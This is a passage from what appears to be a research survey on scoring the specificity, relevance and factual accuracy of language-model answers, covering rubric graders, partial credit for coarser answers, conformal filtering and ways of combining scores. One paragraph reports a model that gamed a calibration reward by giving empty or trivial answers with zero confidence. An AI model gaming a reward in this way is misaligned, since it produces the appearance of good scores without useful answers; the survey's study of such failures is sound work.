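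A rubric for specificity and relevance would be much shorter, so the results on FLASK, a dataset with three criteria scored from 1 to 5, are a closer guide. Qwen3-32B gave the same score with both methods on 70% of criteria, and all three scores matched for 41% of answers. Random variation can't explain the differences, since the models in the study agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the grading. The comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

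Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested accuracy directly in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded about 5,000 criteria from nine sets of human-labelled texts, once with separate calls and once with the whole rubric. This gave 27 comparisons:

| Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric clearly more accurate | 2 |
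| Separate calls clearly more accurate | 2 |
| Within 5 points of each other | 16 |
| Inconclusive | 7 |

The two gains for the whole rubric, each about 6 points, were both on essays by language learners. Luna and Gemini had graded these essays too strictly and were less strict when given the whole rubric, so the gains may come more from milder grading than from a better understanding of the criteria.

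Two graders can be equally accurate but differ in halo. Suppose the generic answer deserves 2 for specificity and 5 for relevance. One grader gives it 3 and 4, and another gives it 1 and 4. Both graders are one point off on each score, but the first shrinks the gap between specificity and relevance from three points to one, while the second keeps it at three. Rao and Callison-Burch measured accuracy and not halo, so their results don't conflict with Sunkavalli's.

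Mikhailov and colleagues found that when graders gave only verdicts, separate calls made little difference on average to how well they matched people's preferences. When the graders also had to explain their verdicts, every one of them matched people less well with separate calls. However, the people had judged all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so their answers may contain some halo effect. A model that grades all five together could match them better partly because it shows the same effect.

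Separate calls are the better default when the gap between specificity and relevance matters, because they reduced halo in the one direct test and lowered accuracy only slightly overall. The evidence on halo is limited to that test, which used six cheap models to grade essays. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

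### Examples, explanations and checks

Scored examples are meant to show a grader what kind of answer earns each mark. Hu and colleagues tried them with GPT-3.5 as the grader of news summaries, and measured the correlation between its scores and human ratings, averaged over four criteria.

| Instructions to the grader | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only a score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
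| Analyse the text, then give a score | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The human scores of the examples were spread evenly over the scale. Five examples helped when the model gave only a score, but the best result came when the model analysed first and saw no examples. A single example did the most harm when the model had to analyse first, perhaps because the model copied the example's reasoning. Written descriptions of each score level made little difference, since GPT-3.5 seemed to rely mainly on the name of the criterion.

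Another drawback of asking graders for explanations is that a convincing one can make a wrong verdict look right. Mikhailov and colleagues found that model graders often gave reasons that supported their own verdicts even when those verdicts differed from people's. Combining the models by majority vote did no better than using the best single model.

Hu and colleagues also tried adding checks. In one version, the model listed problems relevant to the criterion before scoring them by severity. In another, it reviewed its first assessment to see whether it had kept to the criterion. Both helped in some cases, but neither had a consistently large effect. Neither check verified each claim against evidence, so these results are little help in judging whether claim-by-claim checking would work better. SCORE checks each claim, but Shomee and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that scores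 the whole answer at once.

A more reliable way to stop leakage is to withhold information that the grader doesn't need. A grader can tell whether a claim gives a place or a date without seeing the question, and if it can't see the question, it can't mark the claim down for being off topic. The specificity prompt that Shomee and colleagues gave their model graders contains the claim, its details and the sources, but not the question. The human graders saw the question on the same screen, so some of them labeled only the hazard it asked about. Withholding the sources too, and checking in a later call whether they support the claim, would keep the claim's truth from affecting its specificity score.

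## Should a less specific answer earn credit when the model is unsure?

Answer keys for factual questions usually give each answer at only one level of detail. If the key gives a full date of birth, a grader marks the year alone wrong, even if it is correct. A model that knows the year but not the day therefore loses nothing by guessing a day. Replacing an uncertain claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true, called backing off, improves the model's score only if the less specific claim earns some credit.

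Models that give a less specific answer when unsure make fewer errors, and on balance the experiments favour giving them partial credit. It is harder to say how much credit they should get. In long answers, deleting the doubtful claims brings much of the same improvement.

### Several right answers to one question

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, made answer keys with several levels of detail and called the approach GRANOLA. Their set has 12,452 questions, with an average of 2.9 accepted answers each, ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the key lists Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. A language model wrote the less specific answers using short descriptions from Wikidata.

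Each answer gets two scores. It is accurate if it matches any level of the key. Its informativeness depends on the finest level it matches, numbered *i*, where 1 is the finest:

Informativeness = exp(−λ(*i* − 1))

The number λ sets how quickly credit falls as answers become less specific. If λ is 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0.

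Software that scores an answer by its similarity to the exact one can't replace an answer key like this. On one such measure, BLEURT, exact answers averaged 0.83, correct but less specific answers averaged 0.28, and wrong answers averaged 0.26.

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce coarser answers when a model is unsure. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a further prompt merges the answers into the most specific statement consistent with all of them. Asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. These dates share only the year, so the merged answer should be "1958", which is correct. If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, the output is "I don't know".

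The test used two PaLM 2 models, which are now old. Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of ordinary answers by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer, right or wrong. It raised the accuracy of merged answers by nearly 20 points. That figure compares two ways of grading the same merged answers, so it doesn't show that merging reduced errors by that much.

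The table shows roughly what happened to the smaller model's answers. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Method | Wrong | "I don't know" | True but coarse | True at the finest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 36% | 20% | 5% | 39% |
| Merged answers | 36% | 7% | 20% | 37% |

Merging removed about as many errors as letting the model say "I don't know", and it left far fewer questions unanswered. It also lowered the share of exact answers by about 8 points, presumably because the sampled answers sometimes disagreed even when the model's first choice was right. Given these figures, merging raises average informativeness only if a coarse answer earns more than about half the credit of an exact one.

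The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. Accuracy fell steeply with a one-level key as subjects became less well known, but the accuracy of merged answers levelled off with the full key. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have coarse knowledge about even very obscure people, but they acknowledge that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model could answer "Russia" just because a name sounds Russian. Comparing the model with a guesser who sees only the name would show how much of the accuracy comes from knowledge.

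### Backing off within a long answer

A biography contains dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren and colleagues, who measure information by counting the entities that fit a claim, edit such answers one claim at a time. They call the method selective abstraction:

1. The model writes a full answer and splits it into atomic claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
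3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, each of which follows from the one before, and scores those too.
4. A program keeps the finest version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
5. The model combines the remaining claims into readable text.

Suppose the model gives "the season opens on 1 June" a score of 70 and "the season opens in June" a score of 95. A threshold of 60 keeps the day and a threshold of 90 keeps only the month. A threshold of 98 removes the month too, and perhaps the whole claim.

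Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 subjects. They compared selective abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and the amount of information left, so they plotted the first against the second and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

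| Model | Reduction in area, biographies | Reduction in area, LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 9.9% |

For every model, backing off to a less specific claim did better than deleting the claim. When only the day in a date is doubtful, deletion removes the month too, so a model that deletes must keep riskier claims elsewhere to retain the same amount of information.

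The series of versions accounts for only a small part of the benefit. When the models rewrote each doubtful claim in a single step, selective abstraction's lead shrank to about 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. When the models instead followed a single instruction to match the whole answer's level of detail to their uncertainty, their error rate averaged 12 percentage points higher than selective abstraction's on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact, at the same level of retained information.

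The method can't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Given one true and one false claim, gpt-oss-120b assigned higher confidence to the true one only about 74% of the time. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the original claims lacked support. A threshold of 98 reduced that to 17% but kept only 18% of the information.

Fewer errors don't necessarily make an answer more useful, so Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with the originals, taking the majority verdict from three runs. It preferred the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

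GPT-5.2's answers were the exception. The original won 12 of the 20 pairs and the edited version won 3, although GPT-5.2 improved the most on biographies in the table above. In many of these pairs, the two versions were about equally correct and the original was more detailed. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a model that makes few errors has less to gain from giving up detail.

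### A value for each kind of claim

In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each possible outcome a fixed value. Their system can keep a claim as written, replace it with one less specific version, or omit it.

| Choice | If the evidence supports it | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Fine claim | 1 | −1 |
| Coarse claim | 0.6 | −1 |
| Omission | 0 | 0 |

The utility score is the average over all the claims in the original drafts. To find the best choice for one claim, let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports the fine version and *q* the probability that it supports the coarse one. The expected values are:

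Fine: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Coarse: 0.6*q* − (1 − *q*) = 1.6*q* − 1

Omission: 0

The fine claim is better than saying nothing when *p* is above 0.5, and the coarse claim is better than saying nothing when *q* is above 0.625. The coarse claim is better than the fine one when *p* is less than 0.8*q*.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about "1 June" and a 95% chance of being right about "June". The full date is worth 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 and the month is worth 1.6 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.52, so the model should give only the month. If the chance of being right about the full date were 80%, the full date would be worth 0.6 and the model should give it instead.

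In practice nobody knows *p* and *q* exactly, so a program scores how well the evidence supports each version. The system keeps the fine claim if its score passes one threshold, and otherwise keeps the coarse claim if its score passes a second. Huang and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds with the highest utility on separate answers. They also required strong statistical evidence that fewer than 10% of the kept claims were unsupported. This requirement probably made little difference in the main test, since only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts were unsupported.

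That test used 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact prompts. In the table, "specificity kept" counts each fine claim as 1 and each coarse claim as 0.6. The perfect selector is a theoretical limit that always correctly identifies which versions the evidence supports.

| Method | Claims kept | Supported | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
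| Withholding whole answers | 7,365 | 98.2% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Deleting claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Backing off, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Backing off, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
| Perfect selector | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Calibrated backing off raised the share of claims that were supported from 92.3% to 98.7% while keeping 93.8% of the specificity. But deletion alone raised utility from 0.846 to 0.902, and backing off added only 0.011 more. The totals imply that the calibrated system kept about as many specific claims as deletion did, roughly 10,820, and retained about 260 more in a less specific form.

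Even the perfect selector could not replace many more unsupported claims with supported ones. By the same arithmetic, the drafts contained about 900 unsupported claims, and only about 250 of them had a coarser version that the evidence supported. Each claim had only one coarser version here, so a longer series of versions, like the one in selective abstraction, might include a supported version for more of them.

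The fixed thresholds were too cautious. They made about 2,100 claims less specific, more than twice the number of unsupported claims in the drafts, so over half of those edits removed detail that the evidence supported.

#### Where the 0.6 comes from

The data don't establish that a coarse claim should earn 0.6. If it earned 0.5, backing off with fixed thresholds would score about 0.83, which is worse than no editing. But if its edits stayed the same, the calibrated system would keep its small lead over deletion as long as a coarse claim earned more than about 0.1, because few of the coarse claims were unsupported.

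Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, replace the fixed weight with one that depends on how much uncertainty an answer removes. For dates of birth and death, they start from a window of 1,000 years:

Credit = log(1,000 years ÷ length of the period named) ÷ log(1,000 years ÷ 1 day)

A full date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. An error still scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0.

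This can change what a model should do. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being right about a full date, so that giving the full date is worth 0.4, as before. If it has a 95% chance of being right about the year, giving the year is worth 1.54 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.46, so the model should give the year instead. If the less specific answer is a decade, also with a 95% chance of being right, it is worth only 0.29, and the model should give the full date. A fixed weight of 0.6 would value the year and the decade equally, at 0.52.

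The window is also a choice. A thousand years is reasonable for the births of historical figures, but hurricane season opens every year, so a one-year window makes more sense for its opening date. A correct month then earns log(12) ÷ log(365) = 0.42. With the same probabilities as before, the expected credit is 0.35 for "June" and 0.4 for "1 June", so the model should now include the day.

### Training a model to back off

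The methods described so far edit or merge answers after a model has written them. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four models to choose the level of detail themselves, using questions about the births and deaths of well-known people. Each model answered every question 20 times. The training target was the most specific value (a date, a year or something coarser) that at least 16 answers agreed on, whether or not it was true. If the answers had too little in common, the target was "I don't know".

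Training raised accuracy on dates by 9 to 42 percentage points when true but less specific answers counted as correct. A simple rule that shortens every full date to a year could achieve some of this gain. To check whether training did more than make every answer vaguer, Ellinger and Groh compared each trained model with the best such rule for that model, which they picked after seeing the test results. They report that the three smaller models beat this rule but the largest, Gemma 4 31B, did not.

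Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to meet the level of factual precision a user requests. They took biographies written by Mistral-7B and removed the facts it was least confident about until the rest met a target, such as 90% correct. They then trained the model to write the shortened biography when the prompt included that target. Unlike Ellinger and Groh's models, this one learned to leave facts out rather than make them coarser.

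| Share of biographies meeting the target | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model to meet a target didn't help. Training helped, but the model still missed each target more than three-quarters of the time. Oddly, it met the 100% target more often than the 80% one. A biography with no errors also meets the 80% target, so someone who needs 80% would do better to request 100% and accept fewer facts. Newer and larger models may be better at this, but Gong and colleagues tested only Mistral-7B.

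### Setting the error rate in advance

Conformal methods use previously checked answers to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a 2024 version by Mohri and Hashimoto that deletes claims.

Suppose people have checked the answers to 99 questions, claim by claim, and the aim is for 90% of answers to contain no false claims. For each answer, a program finds the lowest confidence threshold that would remove every false claim. It sorts these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th to filter new answers. If a new question is of the same kind, the threshold its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between or after the other 99. So there is a 90% chance that the 90th threshold is high enough to remove every false claim from the new answer.

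The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the old ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or when they added distracting material. Goren and colleagues, who use a similar procedure to choose a threshold for selective abstraction, had more success applying thresholds set on LongFact to biographies. The results were worse than on LongFact itself, but error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets.

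A bigger problem is that an empty answer meets the guarantee, since it contains no false claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied conformal filtering to GPT-6 Luna's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The study reports how many answers were non-empty and how many of those were fully supported, which gives the following breakdown:

| Result for each question | No filter | Filter with a 95% target |
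|---|---|---|
| Non-empty answer, every claim supported | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| Non-empty answer, at least one unsupported claim | 34.7% | 1.9% |
| Empty answer | 0% | 82.8% |

If empty answers count as supported, 98% of the filter's answers are supported. But the share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from about two thirds to less than one sixth. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends reporting the share of claims kept and the share of empty answers along with any such guarantee.

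Deletion works especially badly for short answers, because removing the only claim leaves nothing. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead make the claim vaguer. They had a small Llama model answer each SimpleQA question 100 times. GPT-4o then started with the most common answer, gradually added the answers closest to it, and wrote a statement covering the group at each stage. For example, if the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016. A calibration step then found how many of the 100 answers a statement must cover to reach a target accuracy. On questions held back for testing, accuracy was close to the target.

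Jiang and colleagues also report that their method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o, whose published accuracy on SimpleQA is 38.2%. However, they changed the grading instructions to accept answers less specific than the reference answer, while GPT-4o's published figure is based on the original instructions. Accuracy comparisons that count vague answers as correct need to also report how specific the answers are.

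### True claims that don't help

A claim can become too coarse to tell the reader anything. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At the "somewhat confident" level, it reduced a man's date of birth, 8 May 1994, to the year. At the next level up, "confident", it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Selective abstraction has the same problem at high thresholds. In the edited Cukor biography, he is described as an older adult at the end of his life, and an edited answer about a friend who had stopped replying to messages includes the sentence "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

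Huang and colleagues' utility gives a supported coarse claim 0.6, however coarse it is. A system could replace "the season opens on 1 June" with "the season opens at some point in the year" and almost certainly earn 0.6, which is more than the expected score of 0.52 for "June". Increasing the penalty for errors, as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes for subjects such as medical diagnosis, would favor the empty claim even more. Ellinger and Groh's formula avoids this problem because it gives no credit for a period as long as the whole window.

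A model could also be vague from the start. Huang and colleagues' score treats the draft's content as the fine version, so the generic answer to the Miami question would probably earn full marks. This isn't a problem when comparing different edits of the same drafts, as Huang and colleagues did, but it would reward vagueness if someone used the score to rank or train models. They also warn that backing off could make weak systems look trustworthy, and they recommend reporting the supported share together with the specificity kept.

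A model can quickly learn to exploit this kind of gap during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for stating its confidence accurately but not for answering correctly. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which accurately estimated its chance of being right.

A score that measures information well may still not measure whether the remaining detail is relevant to the question. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, a model explains how the ALS Association's Ice Bucket Challenge went viral. The original answer includes two sums, $115 million raised in eight weeks and another $2.8 million raised during the 2010s. After editing at a threshold of 90, only the $2.8 million remains, which makes a huge campaign look small. Both sums count as information, though neither has much to do with how the challenge spread.

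Whether the same edit leaves an answer useful also depends on the question. An engineer who asks when to test the generators can use "before the season opens in June", but someone who asks on which day the season opens can't. The coarse claim gets a utility score of 0.6 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring this difference. Their "sufficient correctness" is the share of answers that contain enough correct information for someone to work out the answer to the question. A second version counts only answers that were sufficient before filtering, so any loss must come from the filter. They designed these measures for deletion, but the same check would work for backing off. "June" would be sufficient for the engineer's question but not for the question about the day.

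## Should the scores be combined into one, and how?

Teams have to choose between models, and a training run needs a single number to increase. When specificity and relevance favour different answers, someone has to decide how much of one to trade for the other. A formula makes this trade-off explicit, so other people can check it and object. People who see only the two separate scores still weigh them against each other, but they may do it differently each time.

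A single score also makes sense when graders can't separate specificity from relevance. If a halo effect makes both scores reflect the same general impression, reporting them separately makes one finding look like two.

A combined score doesn't show what went wrong. A vague answer and an off-topic answer need different fixes, and a high score for one quality can hide a low score for the other. Shomee and colleagues recommend complementary measures over a single score, partly because a highly relevant answer isn't necessarily a good one.

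It is best to publish both scores every time and to combine them only when a decision requires one number. Readers can calculate a total from the separate scores, which they could not recover if only the total were published.

### Four rules applied to three answers

Suppose a model writes three answers to the same question, and every claim in them is true. The sum in the table weights specificity and relevance at 0.5 each, and the pass mark for relevance is 0.9.

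| Answer | Specificity | Relevance | Sum | Product | Minimum | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | **0.725** | 0.475 | 0.50 | fails |
| B | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.700 | **0.488** | **0.65** | fails |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.285 | 0.30 | **passes** |

The sum picks A, the product and the minimum pick B, and the pass mark leaves only C.

Averaging the two scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other at a fixed rate, however low the other is. An answer with 1.0 for specificity and 0.1 for relevance averages 0.55, which beats an answer with 0.5 for both. That ranking is hard to defend for answers to questions, since more detail about Hurricane Andrew doesn't help an engineer who asked how to prepare for a hurricane.

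Changing the weights doesn't help much. B wins only if the weight on specificity is between about 0.36 and 0.45, and it would be hard to justify choosing a weight that precisely. If B's relevance were 0.70, no pair of weights would make it win, although it would still win if answers were ranked by the minimum of their two scores. A weighted sum can therefore rank a lopsided answer above a balanced one.

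With a product, one quality can still make up for the other in proportion, so halving relevance cancels out a doubling of specificity. A zero for either makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows no compensation. It is also unaffected by changes in the stronger quality, so A would keep its score of 0.50 if its specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.60.

A pass mark rules out any answer with too little relevance, however specific it is, and the most specific answer that passes wins. Relevance above the mark earns nothing extra. The result depends heavily on the mark, with A winning at 0.5 and B at 0.7. Relevance scores are also too imprecise to support a mark of 0.9, since people's own relevance ratings of the hazard answers agreed only weakly. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer addresses what the person asked, is a safer test.

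*MoveBench* (2026), a test of sports and health coaching, uses a similar rule for safety. Three model graders score an answer's good points, but they judge safety separately and can override the score. *MoveBench* recommends reporting how often overrides happen, because an average score wouldn't show this.

### Equal weights don't give equal influence

Relevance scores based on embeddings rarely come close to zero. Suppose a different tool gives the same three answers relevance scores of 0.75, 0.875 and 0.975, which compresses the original scores into the top half of the scale. The order of relevance is unchanged, but A now ranks first by sum, product and minimum. Anyone combining two scores first needs to check what range each one covers in practice.

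*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in rubrics with many criteria. For each criterion, it measures the gap between a grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion and for answers that don't. A criterion with a wider gap has more influence on an equally weighted sum. If relevant answers average 0.9 and irrelevant ones 0.7, while specific answers average 0.8 and vague ones 0.2, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.6, so specificity counts three times as much as relevance.

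Of the methods Fan and colleagues tried, limiting how much any one criterion could add to the difference between two answers worked best. They also rescaled the scores so that every gap was the same, using the correct labels, which a real grader wouldn't have. On one dataset, this lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the random errors around it. Turning each score into a yes or no and counting the yeses did far worse, at 31.4%. This method produces many ties, which count as failures here.

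*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither changing the weights nor adding up the scores hierarchically gave consistent gains when the criteria and the grader's judgements were held fixed. This is probably because many criteria in a long rubric rank the answers the same way, so most weightings produce the same overall ranking. When there are only two criteria and they often rank answers differently, as in the A, B and C example, the weights can decide the result.

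Some researchers would base the weights on reliability. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights treat every criterion as equally reliable, although graders are less sure about tone or helpfulness than about format or length. For the hazard answers, this approach would give specificity more weight, because people agreed about locations much more than about relevance. But a quality that is hard to measure can still matter more, so the weights shouldn't depend on reliability alone.

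Chen and colleagues trained for precision, detail and preference using a reward in which a small weight could make a large difference. In these runs, they kept the preference bonus at 0.1 and varied the weight on the bonus for supported claims.

| Weight on the claims bonus | Factual precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
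| 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The bonus is the weight multiplied by log(1 + supported claims). Going from 29.0 to 44.2 claims raises the logarithm by about 0.41, which adds 0.041 to the reward at a weight of 0.1 but only 0.004 at a weight of 0.01. The accompanying losses in win rate and factual precision lower the reward by about 0.02 in total, so the change raises the overall reward only at the heavier weight. This calculation is rough because the win rates come from a different grader than the one used in training. Chen and colleagues consider the first two settings reasonable, depending on whether someone prefers more direct answers or more detail.

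A term in a combined score can also have almost no influence. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward, the preference term supplied only about a tenth of the average reward. Leaving it out made no measurable difference, though a longer training run might have shown one.

### Correctness has to enter claim by claim

The three answers above contain only true claims. The September answer, which gives the wrong opening date for the season, would get the same scores as the June answer under all four rules. Adding correctness as a third term in the sum would lower the September answer's score, but the answer would keep most of its credit even though its date could mislead the utility.

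Multiplying by the factual precision of the whole answer is stricter, but it still misses which claims are wrong. Consider two answers about when to test the generators, each with two dated claims:

| Answer | Claim | True? | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The season opens on 1 September. | No | Yes |
| First | Hurricane Andrew struck on 24 August 1992. | Yes | No |
| Second | The season opens on 1 June. | Yes | Yes |
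| Second | Hurricane Andrew struck on 24 August 1995. | No | No |

Both answers are equally specific, half true and half relevant, so any rule that combines these totals gives them the same score. But only the second contains something the engineer can use, the date that matters. The solution is to check each claim for truth and relevance, and to give credit for detail only to claims that pass both checks. Only the second answer then gets credit, for one date. The utility score for backing off already gives no credit for unsupported claims, but it has no check for relevance.

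On a set of general instructions, Amatya and colleagues' untrained model made 19.9 supported claims per answer, of which 15.9 were also relevant, so the relevance check removed about a fifth of the supported claims.

Both checks also reject some good claims. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the support check was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed. A score that requires a claim to pass both checks will therefore tend to be too low. This matters less for comparing models if the mistakes affect them all equally, but nobody has shown that they do.

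### Earlier joint scores

#### Meena's average

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot, and a score for comparing it with other chatbots. People first judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation. If it did, they judged whether it was specific to that conversation. "That's nice" would not be a specific reply to someone who loves tennis, but a remark about Roger Federer would. The score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

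"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" scores a chatbot by averaging the percentage of its replies that people judge sensible and the percentage they judge specific. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as not specific, so each reply earns 0, a half or 1. The researchers tested the score on a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". People judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, for a score of 35%. The chatbot DialoGPT had fewer sensible replies, at 62%, but 39% of its replies were specific, so it scored higher, at 51%.

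The average can hide differences too. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, tied at 56%:

| Chatbot | Sensible and specific | Sensible only | Not sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Cleverbot | 45% | 23% | 32% |

Cleverbot gave more specific replies and also more nonsense. The nonsense could be off topic, illogical or false, because the first question covers all three.

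#### TruthfulQA's joint share

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" every time. The paper therefore also reports the share of answers that are both true and informative. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises, a definition that partly covers both relevance and specificity.

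The best model in the main test, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% and 87%. Different prompts changed how often GPT-3's answers were true but not how often they were both true and informative, so added caution did not raise the combined score.

The results also show why scores should be combined within each answer before they are averaged across answers. 58% of GPT-3's answers were truthful and 63% were informative. Averaging those rates gives about 60%, and multiplying them gives about 37%, but only 21% of the answers were both truthful and informative. Both estimates are far too high because 42% of the answers were informative but false.

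#### F1@K for long answers

A long answer can be partly true, so a yes or no is too crude. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, used a score called F1@K, which they adopted from an earlier method. It combines factual precision with an estimate of coverage. If *S* of an answer's *T* claims have support, and a complete answer needs *K* supported claims, then:

Precision = *S* ÷ *T*

Coverage = *S* ÷ *K*, up to a maximum of 1

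F1@K = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

The last line is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. Like a product, it is zero if either number is zero. The table shows it for three invented answers.

| Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@K if *K* is 20 | F1@K if *K* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
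| 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The one-claim answer has perfect precision but scores very badly, which is appropriate if the question calls for a long reply. Amatya and colleagues found this pattern in a method whose training had shortened biographies to about one sentence. After they filtered out irrelevant claims, the method had a precision of 37%, compared with 28% for the untrained model, but its F1@K was 0.04, compared with 0.33.

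The choice of *K* can affect a score as much as the answer itself does. Doubling *K* turns a near tie between the two longer answers into a wide gap. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so an answer's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Chen and colleagues call *K* "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

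*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *K* as the number of supported facts that a user wants. This is a better definition, but few users could say what that number is. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids the problem because its task is to include every claim from a supplied list, so *K* is the length of the list.

F1@K counts claims without measuring how detailed they are or whether they address the question, so it isn't a joint score for specificity and relevance. Song and colleagues' method also skips advice, so the date is the only part of the June answer that would clearly count.

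### Weighting missing facts by importance

F1@K gives every supported claim the same weight, so a minor fact about Hurricane Andrew counts as much as the opening date of the season. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that existing measures of factual precision barely change when an answer gets key information wrong. It recommends weighting claims by importance but doesn't settle how to choose the weights. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives more weight to claims that more of them make. This is easy to automate, but it could favour commonplace statements, since models may be most likely to agree on things that are true of any hurricane.

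Jafari and colleagues apply importance weights to coverage. They extract facts from retrieved documents, and a model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for its salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them:

Importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

Weighted coverage is the total importance of the facts that an answer includes, divided by the total importance of all the facts. Suppose the documents for the Miami question yield three facts:

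| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The season opens on 1 June. | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Storms can halt chlorine deliveries. | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Andrew struck in August 1992. | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

An answer that includes only the opening date covers one of the three facts, but its weighted coverage is 2.00 ÷ 4.25 = 47%. An answer that includes only the sentence about Andrew has a weighted coverage of 12%.

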